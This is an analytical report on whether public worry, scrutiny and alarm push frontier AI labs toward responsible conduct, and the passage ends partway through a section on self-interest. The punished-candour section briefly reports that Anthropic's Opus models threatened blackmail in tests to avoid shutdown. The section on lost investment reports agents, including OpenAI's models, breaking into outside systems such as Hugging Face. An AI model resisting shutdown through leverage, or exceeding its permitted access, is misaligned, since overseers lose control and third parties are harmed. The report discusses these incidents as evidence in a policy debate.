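# Does public fear of AI make AI companies more responsible?

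## The question and how public worry can reach a company

Many people worry about artificial intelligence (AI), and the people who build and sell it disagree about whether the worry does any good. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has called fear of AI "healthy and necessary" (The Independent, *Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman warns against 'uncontrollable' AI*). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks the public is right to be scared of a few companies holding the power (Financial Express, *'Trust us': Billionaire Sam Altman hits back at AI debate 'framing'*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Axios that scaring workers and companies away from AI is the greater danger (*Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, 2026).

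Their disagreement conflates three questions: whether the fear is warranted, whether it changes what AI companies do, and whether that change lowers the risk. AI researchers' views give some support to the claim that the fear is warranted. In 2024, Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company ties. According to Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), over half put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or more. The survey measured researchers' beliefs rather than the risk itself, and even a perfect measure of the risk would not show how fear of it affects a company.

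A fear can be warranted and still do harm. Suppose AI does make devastating cyberattacks easier, and frightened legislators respond by requiring every developer to obtain a certificate that tests for the wrong thing. Engineers who had been looking for weaknesses would then spend their weeks on paperwork. An exaggerated fear can also do good. If people wrongly believe that a chatbot is about to seize the power grid, the company might invite outside testers in to reassure them, and the testers might find an ordinary security hole that nobody had looked for. Better conduct at one company may not make the world safer if a cautious lab holds its model back for a year and its customers go to a careless one. Tokarev Sela, who runs an AI company, recognizes some of both effects of fear in *Why public uncertainty is a defining challenge of the AI era*, asking the industry to treat public anxiety as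 feedback and warning that it could stall useful adoption.

### Responsible development, and three kinds of pressure

The companies this report covers are mainly the frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, wrote in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that a responsible AI company would test its systems for safety and security during development, judge their likely social effects before release, and be willing to delay a release or abandon a project. They count a system as responsibly developed if most people would tolerate its risks, given how severe the harm could be, and would accept the evidence behind the risk estimate.

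Outsiders can hardly apply that threshold, because they can't measure a model's risk directly and they disagree about how much risk is tolerable. Conduct is easier to check, so it makes sense to define responsible development as observable conduct that lowers risk: a company tests its models before release, fixes known faults, reports incidents, secures its models against theft and misuse, and delays release when a model fails its tests. This is a usable but imperfect proxy for safety, since a company could do all of it and still release something dangerous.

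Each item on the list takes time or money. Askell and colleagues argue that this hurts a company most where being first to market is the biggest advantage. They concede that being first is not always an advantage, since latecomers can use the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. But where it is, public pressure has to threaten a company with a bigger loss than slowing down would cause.

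"Pressure" covers public concern, scrutiny and alarm. Public concern is worry about harms from AI as it shows up in polls, protests, purchases and votes. Peskowitz and Law describe people in the United States and Britain as more concerned than optimistic about AI in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (2025). Scrutiny is outside examination of what a company does, by journalists, auditors, researchers, courts, legislators or campaigners. The reporters who in 2018 covered Google's work on Project Maven, a US military project to classify drone video, were scrutinising Google, whatever the public felt about it. Alarm means public messages that stress severe danger, whether or not they are accurate. For example, when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", as Axios reported in *Labs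 are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

The three are easy to confuse because they often occur together. But a frightened public may not know what any particular company is doing, and an auditor may report a serious fault that hardly anyone reads about. Tom's Hardware pointed out in *AI leaders clash over safety fears* that Coxon's warning included no internal documents and no specific harms, so a reader could become much more worried while learning little about either company's testing.

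### Five channels from worry to conduct

Public worry affects a company only when someone who controls something the company needs acts on it. In *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021), Cihon, Schuett and Baum examine nine groups that can influence how a company governs its AI, including workers, investors, the public, the media and governments. They stress that these groups also influence one another. For example, press coverage can spread workers' objections, stir up the public and prompt a government to step in. For a frontier lab, the most important routes are through customers, staff, investors and insurers, courts, and legislators.

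Customers can leave, which reduces a company's revenue. This rewards care only if buyers can learn how risky a product is and whether a rival's is safer. Economists have long argued that markets push firms towards safety when buyers know this. AI buyers mostly lack this information. Askell and colleagues compare them to airline passengers, who cannot inspect the aviation software. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) likens the result to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers discount every seller's claims equally because they cannot tell good products from bad ones marketed in the same language. The careful company then pays for its precautions but cannot charge more for its product. Buyers could wait to see which systems fail, but that is a poor plan if a failure might be irreversible. A failure may also harm people who were never customers.

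Still, labs have reason to care what ordinary users think, even when the large contracts come from businesses. Anthropic told investors in its stock-market prospectus, made public in October 2026, that people who like its chatbot Claude go on to promote it at work, as The New Republic noted in *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). How many users must leave to affect a lab is a separate question. In March 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT, which opposed OpenAI's new contract with the US Department of Defense, claimed more than 2.5 million supporters. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users, according to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). QuitGPT's claimed supporters equalled less than 0.3% of that number, and they included people who had only shared news of the boycott.

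Staff are much better informed than outsiders. They can see whether a model failed a test and whether anyone delayed the release, so they need to learn less before they act. If they leave, the company loses skilled people who are hard to replace. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) argues that a company with a better reputation for safety will probably find it easier to recruit the best talent. Employees can also object and stay. An OpenAI researcher wrote publicly of the defence contract that "I personally don't think this deal was worth it", according to Outlook Business' *'Cancel ChatGPT' Movement*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, endorsed Coxon's warning while maintaining that Anthropic was trying its best. Resigning may make a lab less cautious if the worried employees who leave are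 replaced by people who are not worried.

Investors need to learn that unsafe conduct will cost them money. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and its results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. In principle, shareholders can complain to management, vote on resolutions, replace the board, sell their shares or sue, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. But at Anthropic, a single share that the founders control collectively carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, as Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The Los Angeles Times concluded in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that public shareholders would have no voice in running the company. They could still sell, but investors do not always sell for the sake of caution. When the heads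 of several labs called for a slowdown in September 2026, many investors responded by selling and share prices fell, according to Business Today's *Machine vs. man* (2026), so the market pressure in that case was against slowing down.

Insurers might do better, because an insurer who understands a risk can charge a careless company more. But the insurer must know roughly how likely a disaster is and how large it could be, and there is no history of AI catastrophes to work from. CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic warned any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, may lack the capacity to cover such a catastrophe. If no insurer will write a policy, the company has no premium that would rise if it were careless.

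In court, the person harmed must learn that an AI system did the damage and which company to hold answerable. The company stands to lose damages and legal costs. This may work tolerably for injuries to identifiable people, but it works badly for diffuse harms such as declining trust in what people read online. It also fails for the largest harms because, as Askell and colleagues observe, a company can lose no more than it is able to pay. If a hypothetical model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage and its maker is worth $1 trillion, society's expected loss is $100 billion while the company's is only $10 billion, so a lab that cared only about its own finances would count just a tenth of the expected damage.

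Legislators need to know that voters care and which rule would help. They can learn from polls and protests that voters care, but very little about which rule to choose. Askell and colleagues warn that regulators who cannot assess a system's risk may be either too strict or too lax. Companies have a great deal at stake, including fines, limits on what they may release, and permission to build the data centres they depend on. A column in The Manila Times (2026) compares their position to that of the banks after 2008, when distrust led to demands for tighter rules.

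Political backlash also tends to affect careful companies along with careless ones. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt its business even if its own models were not involved, as Boston 25 News reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A lab's own good behaviour therefore protects it only partly, which gives it a reason to want its rivals held to the same standard.

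### Symbolic compliance

All these people act on what they can see or find out, and a company can change what they see without changing much else. In symbolic compliance, a company adopts outward signs of safety, such as policies and pledges, but leaves its core practice as it was. This is usually easier than changing core practice. A lab can write a statement of principles in a few weeks, whereas it may lose its lead if it delays a model by three months. Cihon and colleagues report a concern that published principles may make AI companies appear to serve the public interest when they don't.

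Symbolic compliance makes the effect of public worry hard to study because it looks like success. When a company responds to public worry by publishing a policy, the worry subsides, and perhaps so does the pressure that could have produced a real change. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accuses technology companies of something similar. He wrote that they have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, as Axios reported. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

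A pledge may still be useful, because staff and journalists can later quote it back at the company, and it is sometimes the first step towards a change in practice. But it should count as responsible development only once the company has acted on it, such as by postponing a release or disclosing an incident.

### The missing comparison

The ideal test of whether public worry makes a lab more responsible would compare the same lab with and without public pressure, over the same months and with the same technology and rivals. Any difference in testing, reporting or delay would be the effect of the pressure. The comparison would also have to run long enough to show whether that difference made anybody safer.

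Nobody can run that test, and the backlash against OpenAI's defence contract gives some idea of how much that matters. ChatGPT uninstalls jumped 295% on Saturday, February 28, 2026, the day after OpenAI announced the deal, according to figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower in Mint's *Mass exodus looms for OpenAI*. Altman soon admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and said OpenAI would revise the contract to add protections against surveillance. The customer channel may have been at work, but the United States and Israel attacked Iran that same Saturday, and SlashGear, in *Cries To 'Cancel ChatGPT' Grow Over Recent Department Of Defense Deal*, took the uninstalls as a sign of how unpopular the war was. OpenAI's staff were also arguing about the deal. Altman might have gone back to the Pentagon because of the customers, the staff or the headlines, or he might have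 done so anyway.

The longer-term figures also don't show clearly whether the contract drove users away. ChatGPT's share of the AI assistant market fell from more than half at the start of the year to 46.4% by May 31, as Pearl reported in *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (2026). A campaigner could attribute that drop to the contract, but Hale noted in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) that more consumers were choosing Google's Gemini, and that ChatGPT still had over a billion monthly users.

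More data of the same kind would not solve this problem. There are only a handful of frontier labs, public worry reaches all of them at about the same time, and outsiders cannot observe much of the conduct that matters. Researchers have therefore used several partial methods. A formal model can isolate the effect of pressure exactly, but only under the model's assumptions. In an experiment, researchers can show a warning to some people and withhold it from others, which gives a true comparison, though of individuals rather than companies. Insiders can describe what moved their employer, but they may have reasons to flatter or blame it. Auditors can record what a company did but usually cannot tell why. Case histories preserve the order of events without ruling out rival explanations. Older industries offer decades of records, but their firms differ from AI labs in ways that may matter a good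 deal. Because these methods have different weaknesses, a finding supported by several of them deserves more trust than one that rests on a single method.

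## The argument that worry and scrutiny make AI companies safer

People who want more outside pressure on AI companies often start from the idea that anyone who builds a technology with very large downsides should meet stricter standards than an ordinary firm. This high-standard argument circulates mostly in fragments, in interviews, resignation letters and campaigners' statements. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

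1. The possible harm from frontier AI is very large, and much of it would fall on people who never agreed to take the risk.
2. Developers know more about the risk than outsiders do, and they profit from moving fast.
3. Law lags behind the technology.
4. So developers should meet stricter standards than ordinary companies, beyond what the law currently asks.
5. Public worry supplies the pressure that makes them do so.

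Among the heads of the labs, Altman (2026) came close to making this argument in *Our principles*, where he wrote that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny given the weight of what we are doing". He ties how much scrutiny OpenAI deserves to the stakes, but he doesn't say that scrutiny has ever changed how the company acts. J.B. Branch of the watchdog group Public Citizen made a version of the argument in August 2026, after dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter urging governments to pay for defences against AI-run cyberattacks. According to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*, Branch replied that if the danger justified urgent public action, it also justified binding rules and independent oversight for the companies creating it.

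The labs' own leaders provide much of the support for the claims about harm, knowledge and law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Even if the true chance is a tenth of that, few people would board an airliner with a 2.5% chance of crashing, and refusing a flight is easier than avoiding the risks of AI. *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that when an interviewer asked Amodei in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman to make such decisions, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one."

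Amodei has also written that AI companies have the greatest expertise in using their models, and that their governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he also warned that so much money is at stake that AI leaders will feel tempted to hide red flags. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of legislators to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

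The claim that AI companies owe the public exceptional care is much easier to accept than the claim that public worry will make them take it, and plenty of critics hold only the first. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) calls for regulation, arguing that money directs technology unless regulation changes the incentives, and that Amodei's company, which was preparing to sell shares and boasting of a $30 trillion market, should not police itself. David Robinson, who led the preparation of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, thinks the labs are not nearly careful enough, but he focuses on the companies' culture rather than on particular rules or new laws. According to Delo's *Podjetja UI niso niti približno dovolj previdna*, he wants them to borrow expertise from nuclear power and aviation. Neither proposal requires the public to be afraid, though fear might help to get them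 adopted.

### What AI leaders say about fear

Altman gave the best-known endorsement of fear in March 2023, when he told ABC News that people should be happy that OpenAI was "a little bit scared" of its technology. Harrison Dupré reported in *OpenAI CEO Warns That Competitors Will Make AI That's More Evil* that Altman added that if he claimed not to be scared, people should either distrust him or be very unhappy that he had the job. His point is sensible, but limited. A lab leader who saw no danger would have little reason to look for it, but Altman was describing his own fear, which could lead OpenAI to test a model for an extra month without the public playing any part in the decision.

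Outsiders also couldn't tell how scared Altman was or what he did about it. Harrison Dupré pointed out that OpenAI had just released GPT-4 while withholding its size, training data and training method, and thought the company was doing "much more telling than showing". But Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns that other A.I. developers*, noted that OpenAI had published a "system card", which described how its testers had tried to get dangerous information out of GPT-4, such as how to make a hazardous chemical from kitchen supplies, and how the company had fixed the problems before launch. The system card is better evidence of care than the interview because it concerns what OpenAI did.

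A developer's own fear can still change its conduct. Altman recalls in *Our principles* that OpenAI was once nervous about releasing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of GPT-2, an early language model. He now calls that worry misplaced, but says it led to "iterative deployment", the company's strategy of releasing successive models so that society can adapt to each. Whether this change made anyone safer is debatable, since it also gives OpenAI a safety reason for selling its products.

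Mustafa Suleyman called fear of AI "healthy and necessary" in December 2025, while he was guest-editing BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme. He meant listeners' fear as well as his own. According to The Independent, he added that anyone who wasn't a little bit afraid wasn't paying attention, which supports the view that fear is a reasonable response to the facts. "Necessary" suggests that fear also achieves something, presumably the stronger guardrails he called for on the same programme. But legislators would have to impose those guardrails, and Suleyman did not claim that Microsoft behaves better when frightened people are watching it.

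Altman went further at a Salesforce conference in September 2026, saying that "the world is right to be afraid of this". LBC's *'You can trust us', Open AI boss Sam Altman insists* took "this" to mean AI itself, but the longer quotation in Constantin (2026), *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says*, shows that he meant a few AI companies gaining too much power. That fear is a good reason for outside pressure, because a company can't credibly check its own power. Yet TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says 'the world is right to be afraid'* reported that he said in the same conversation that the world "should trust that we are going to do the right thing". People who took that advice would have little reason to scrutinise OpenAI.

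Altman said he wanted people to see OpenAI as "the most responsible company", according to Axios (2026). This is a reputational incentive, meaning the gain or loss a company expects from how customers, staff, investors and officials regard its conduct. If he means it, public opinion has some influence on him. But symbolic compliance would serve him just as well if outsiders couldn't distinguish it from real compliance.

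### Wiblin's case for organised pressure

Wiblin makes a more direct case that outside pressure works. In a late-2026 episode recorded after what he regarded as serious scandals at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, he called for a stronger effort to hold AI companies to account. He wants employees to object loudly and sometimes to quit and speak out, and journalists to uncover what the public has a right to know. He also wants well-informed critics to explain exactly what a company did wrong, and advocates to make sure people hear about it.

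He thinks this works partly because many people inside the companies want to do the right thing. The companies also fear that their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep the people they need. He also thinks events are now moving so fast that there often won't be time to wait for governments.

If a reporter reveals that a lab skipped a safety test, employees who hadn't known may ask about it at the next staff meeting, and applicants may bring it up in interviews. A manager who had wanted the test can now argue that skipping it hurt the lab more than a delay would have. The lab might reinstate the test within a week, even with no new law and no lost customers.

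The reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 supports Wiblin's point about speed. Coxon's post drew more than 170 million views, and AI risk became a national political issue in the United States within days. But the House of Representatives had just begun a seven-week recess, and Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* concluded that nobody would force the labs to change in the next few months. Some company leaders still signalled that they might slow down voluntarily, especially if their rivals did too. So worry can change what executives say much faster than it changes legislation.

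Wiblin's argument depends less on the general public than the high-standard argument does. It relies mostly on informed critics and conscientious employees, and general public anxiety about AI mainly makes their words matter more. He calls the track record of such efforts "pretty remarkable" for the modest amount of work behind them, but he is an advocate, and whether he is right depends on the individual cases. Because his mechanism works through employees' consciences, it will have the most effect at companies whose employees have strong ones, and would have little effect at a lab that hired only people untroubled by AI risk.

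### Uneven pressure

If pressure mostly slows the careful labs, a careless one may take the lead. In the same 2023 interview, Altman warned that other developers would not impose some of the safety limits that OpenAI did. According to Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?*, every company may prefer a slower race, but none wants to be the only one to slow down.

Pressure could backfire by slowing down a careful lab. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful lab would have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if it were first to reach some dangerous capability, and that its careless rival would have a 10% chance. The careful lab is 70% likely to get there first, so the overall risk is 4.4%. Critics then push the careful lab into extra testing, which halves its own risk to 1% but cuts its chance of being first to 50%. The overall risk rises to 5.5%, even though the careful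 lab became safer. The pressure would have reduced the overall risk only if the careful lab's chance of being first had stayed above about 62%.

So a lot depends on how much of its lead a lab gives up by being careful, and the evidence on that is mixed. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic set out to create a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety and a careful one can succeed commercially. Karpf, who distrusts him, observes that Anthropic is beating OpenAI at its own game. He means this as a reason to doubt that Amodei is disinterested, but it is also evidence that a reputation for caution isn't commercially fatal. Actual caution may be a much greater commercial burden than the reputation, however, and Rogelberg reported that Amodei has complained of "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", which he said Anthropic's safety work made even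 harder to bear.

The best reply to the objection is that every company should face the same standard. If pressure halved both labs' risks in the example without changing their chances of being first, the overall risk would fall to 2.2%. Financial Express makes the same point about regulation, arguing that safety stops being a competitive disadvantage once every frontier developer faces the same rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed principles for legislation alongside voluntary steps that Anthropic was taking. According to Constantin, Altman has said that no company should make its safety depend on what its rivals do, a principle that would solve the problem if every company followed it.

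I find the appeal to common rules persuasive as a goal, but it sits badly with the rest of the high-standard argument.

The public is supposed to put pressure on companies because the law is too slow, but until it catches up, that pressure will fall unevenly. Rules made in one country also don't bind labs in another. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying it would give Chinese firms an advantage, LBC reported. Altman thinks the United States and China should cooperate on safety rules even as they compete, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). But the two governments did not seem close to a deal in their recent comments, according to Understanding AI.

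Until common rules exist, critics can try to practice discriminating scrutiny, which means treating careful developers better than careless ones. They disagree about whether they should. The blogger awestover, in *A mistake too critical of Anthropic specifically*, decided he had been too hard on Anthropic, and now tells people who insist on making AI more capable to do it there, because he thinks the safety culture is better. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, takes the opposite view, saying in Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic". Her position makes sense if the aim is a treaty that stops every lab, since a comparatively careful company is still competing to build AI. But if no treaty comes, shaming the staff of the more careful labs could drive away the employees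 Wiblin's mechanism depends on.

### Too broad an audience

When a company answers to the general public, most of the people judging it can't follow the details. Suppose a lab can either sign a pledge never to build killer robots or spend the same effort redesigning a test so that its models can't recognise it as a test. Almost anyone can understand the pledge, but perhaps only a few hundred people could judge whether the new test is any good. A lab that wants public approval will sign the pledge, even if the test would do more for safety.

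The public may also demand the wrong rules. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #138 Part 2*, wrote that polls reliably show that people want to regulate AI in ways he believes would go too far. His example is a rule that would hold chatbots to professional standards of care on every subject and make their developers liable whenever advice led to harm. He doubts that chatbots could survive even a weakened version of this rule. Another writer he quotes thinks the public is right to want broad liability.

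The public's attention also does not go to whoever offers the most information. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he had lost faith in the labs to make responsible decisions on their own. He also published a set of principles for people involved in the AI race. Coxon's short post attracted far more attention, and Understanding AI could not explain why.

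Even a company that takes public distrust seriously may not respond with more safety work. Willison (2026) quoted Amodei as saying that Anthropic would win back trust by "actually curing cancer", and that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. Amodei may be right about what people want, but a lab that tried to win trust this way would have a reason to develop AI faster.

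Defenders of public pressure can reply that the public doesn't have to judge the details. Auditors, specialist journalists and independent researchers can do that, and if they publish their findings, public worry makes those findings harder for a company to ignore. Wiblin's call for "highly informed people" to explain what companies are doing fits this arrangement. The arrangement works only if the experts are independent of the companies and the public listens to them rather than to whoever is most alarming.

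The objection also assumes that the lab's judgment is good, which its critics doubt. Saunders argues for principles that hold up even if the person following them is wrong, including principles that help people tell whether racing is the best path or a "hubristic self-delusion". A simple rule such as "don't release a model that has failed its safety tests" will sometimes be too strict, but outsiders can check whether a lab followed it, and the lab can't easily rationalize breaking it.

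### Punished candour

Companies that disclose the most about their failures also give critics the most material. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that some versions of its Opus model had threatened blackmail during tests to avoid being shut down. That November it announced that it had stopped a large cyberattack carried out mainly by AI. According to Rogelberg, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded that people seeking "regulatory capture" were scaring everyone with dubious studies so that regulators would eliminate open-source models. Others accused Anthropic of "safety theater". Alexander considers the charge of a corporate plot plainly false, partly because the leaders now giving these warnings gave them before they had AI companies. Even when such accusations are unfair, they can discourage disclosure just as much.

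Suppose a company loses *D* if it discloses a fault and *H* if it hides the fault and someone finds out, and let *q* be the chance that someone does. A company that cares only about its own losses will disclose when *D* is less than *q* × *H*. If disclosure costs $10 million and exposure costs $50 million, it will disclose as long as the chance of exposure is above 20%. If harsher criticism doubles the cost of disclosure, the chance of exposure has to be above 40%.

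The best reply follows from the same sum. Critics can blame a company for the fault and still give it credit for the report, which keeps *D* down, and they can treat concealment as much worse than the original fault, which raises *H*. Journalists and whistleblowers raise *q*, though this may be difficult because employees don't always feel free to talk. Mowshowitz says in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that cultural pressure, and sometimes a lack of permission, discourages current lab employees from discussing their views on extinction risk. He singles out Anthropic, which critics accuse more often than any other company of playing up the danger.

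Harsh criticism has not stopped Anthropic from disclosing attempts to misuse its models. Financial Express noted that it was still reporting them in September 2026, including attempts to use the models for biological weapons research. But Anthropic has built its reputation partly on openness, and going quiet would damage it. A company with no such reputation might respond to the same criticism by saying nothing. Mandatory reporting would remove that option. Altman favours more openness about serious accidents, according to Fortune, though Wiblin says that a draft federal bill Anthropic circulated in 2026 would have barred US states from requiring companies to report incidents.

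## The argument that alarm does harm

Critics of AI alarm make at least five complaints: it scares off investment that would make AI safer, it leads to bad laws, it serves the people who raise it, it speeds up the race to build AI, and it provokes violence. Critics often combine these complaints, but each could be true without the others, and some even conflict. For instance, if alarm scares investors away from AI, it is a poor way to advertise AI.

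### Lost investment

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has argued throughout 2026 that fear makes AI less safe by discouraging investment. In January he told the No Priors podcast that 90% of the messaging about AI was pessimistic, and that "we're scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer". According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society*, he also thought it "too simplistic" to dismiss either the optimists or the pessimists entirely.

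He was less conciliatory by the summer. In July he told Axios that talk of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense". *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI* (Hong, 2026) reports that in September he said governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" rather than hypothetical harm, and compared AI to cars, which became safer as the technology advanced. Seat-belt laws and crash tests also helped make cars safer. Later that month he called predictions of doom "hurtful", according to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026).

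Huang's argument holds only if fear reduces spending on AI and the lost spending would have made AI safer. The second condition is plausible in some cases. If a hospital is too nervous to try an AI system, the developer loses the fee and the reports of mistakes it could have used to improve the system. But Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI* objected that Huang never explained how spending more on AI infrastructure would make anyone safer.

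Total investment is also a poor measure of safety spending. Suppose a lab spends 5% of a $10 billion budget on safety. If alarm cut the budget to $6 billion but persuaded the lab to spend 10% of it on safety, safety spending would rise from $500 million to $600 million. The money for making models more powerful would fall by more than 40%.

It isn't clear that fear has reduced investment much either. Share prices fell in September when several lab leaders called for a slowdown. But at a Goldman Sachs conference that month, Huang said Nvidia could grow by 70% the following year and stood by his forecast of $3 trillion to $4 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Dismisses Anthropic Exec's AI Doomsday Warning*.

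At the same conference, Huang weakened his own argument. He said people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products, and asked "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. If he is right, fear brings money into at least one kind of safety work. Nvidia itself launched a platform on September 28 for keeping AI agents within the limits their users set. The launch followed several incidents in which agents broke into outside systems, and an Nvidia vice president said the platform could have stopped OpenAI's models from hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incidents may have mattered more to Nvidia than the alarm about them, but the alarm evidently didn't stop Nvidia from launching the platform.

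Huang has an obvious commercial interest, since he sells more chips if AI grows faster and faces fewer restrictions. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was "talking his own book" but was also a genuine techno-optimist. Huang does not oppose safety work. He told CBS News that the industry should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should", and *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reported that he regards safety as mainly an engineering problem. The weaker version of his claim, that engineers do more for safety than frightening speeches do, is easy to accept. But a company still needs a reason to pay the engineers, and outside pressure may provide one.

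### Bad rules

Critics use the term "technopanic" for public fear of a new technology that is out of proportion to the evidence. Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, applied the term to fears about children's safety online, privacy and cybersecurity. He argues that such fears lead to precautionary rules, which restrict a technology before anyone has shown that it does harm, and so prevent people from learning by trial and error. He would rather teach people to cope with the risks, according to the summary on the blog Technology Liberation Front (2013).

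In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) extended the argument to AI. They describe a competition among headline writers that began in earnest in February 2023, when a *New York Times* columnist published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. By June, *Time* had put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover. They worry that such language pushes officials towards rules that block useful inventions. Their most extreme example is a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, that governments be willing to bomb data centres that broke an international ban. They also concede that AI can pose real threats and that many of its critics argue calmly.

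The best explanation of how a fear might grow out of proportion comes from an older paper about pollution and other hazards. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, start from the "availability heuristic", the mental shortcut by which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. They then describe how this shortcut can feed on itself:

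1. A striking event gives people a vivid example of some danger, and some of them say they are worried.
2. Others who know little about the danger take these worries as evidence. If three friends think the water is poisoned, a fourth may reasonably suspect that they know something.
3. Some people have doubts but keep quiet, or pretend to agree, because they don't want to look callous or stupid. Listeners cannot hear the missing doubts, so the danger seems more certain than it is.
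4. All this talk makes examples still easier to recall, which alarms more people. Activists whom Kuran and Sunstein call "availability entrepreneurs" help it along by keeping the danger in the news.
5. Officials respond to the public's demands, even if their own experts think the risk is small.

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in New York State where a chemical company had dumped more than 21,000 tons of waste before a neighbourhood grew up around it. In 1978, after reading alarming newspaper stories, a resident named Lois Gibbs went door to door organising protests. She and her neighbours later carried coffins to the state capitol to stay in the news. The governor, who was fighting for re-election, agreed to move 239 families at public expense, and President Carter later ordered the relocation of another 700. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law,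 which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion. Yet a 1982 government study of 6,000 samples of soil, air and water found no evidence of contamination at Love Canal, and Kuran and Sunstein consider it unproven that the site ever posed a significant risk to anyone.

AI seems to fit this pattern. In *Availability Cascades*, the investor Marc Andreessen, a prominent opponent of AI regulation, calls the availability cascade the most important idea he has come across in 20 years. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes a related complaint, that lawmakers' "instinct to legislate outruns its justification" more often than not.

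But a belief that spreads through a cascade can still be true. Kuran and Sunstein write that campaigns of this kind "often produce social benefits" by drawing attention to neglected problems, and they count the struggle for black civil rights among their examples of cascades. They also note that the same process can lead a whole society to dismiss a grave danger. Someone who calls the fear of AI a cascade still has to show that it is exaggerated. Scientists could do this at Love Canal by testing the soil, but they can't test AI systems that don't exist yet.

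Kuran and Sunstein expect people with a lot of information of their own to be harder to sway, so a cascade also explains the public's fear better than the fear AI researchers reported in the 2024 survey. Researchers do care about their reputations, but social pressure may silence worried researchers as well as sceptical ones, as Mowshowitz says it does inside the labs.

Even when a scare produces bad rules, there are remedies other than silence. Kuran and Sunstein propose giving civil servants more protection from sudden public demands, having independent scientists review the evidence, and weighing the costs and benefits of new rules. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, adds that a strong demand for precaution gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. That is a good objection to banning AI merely because it might be dangerous,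 and an equally good objection to treating the absence of rules as the safe default.

### Self-interest

Alarm might benefit the companies that raise it in two ways. It can advertise their products, since a model that could destroy the world must be very capable. It can also justify rules that only large companies can afford to follow. If a law required an audit that cost $5 million a year, a lab with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue on the audit, while a startup with $10 million in revenue would spend half.

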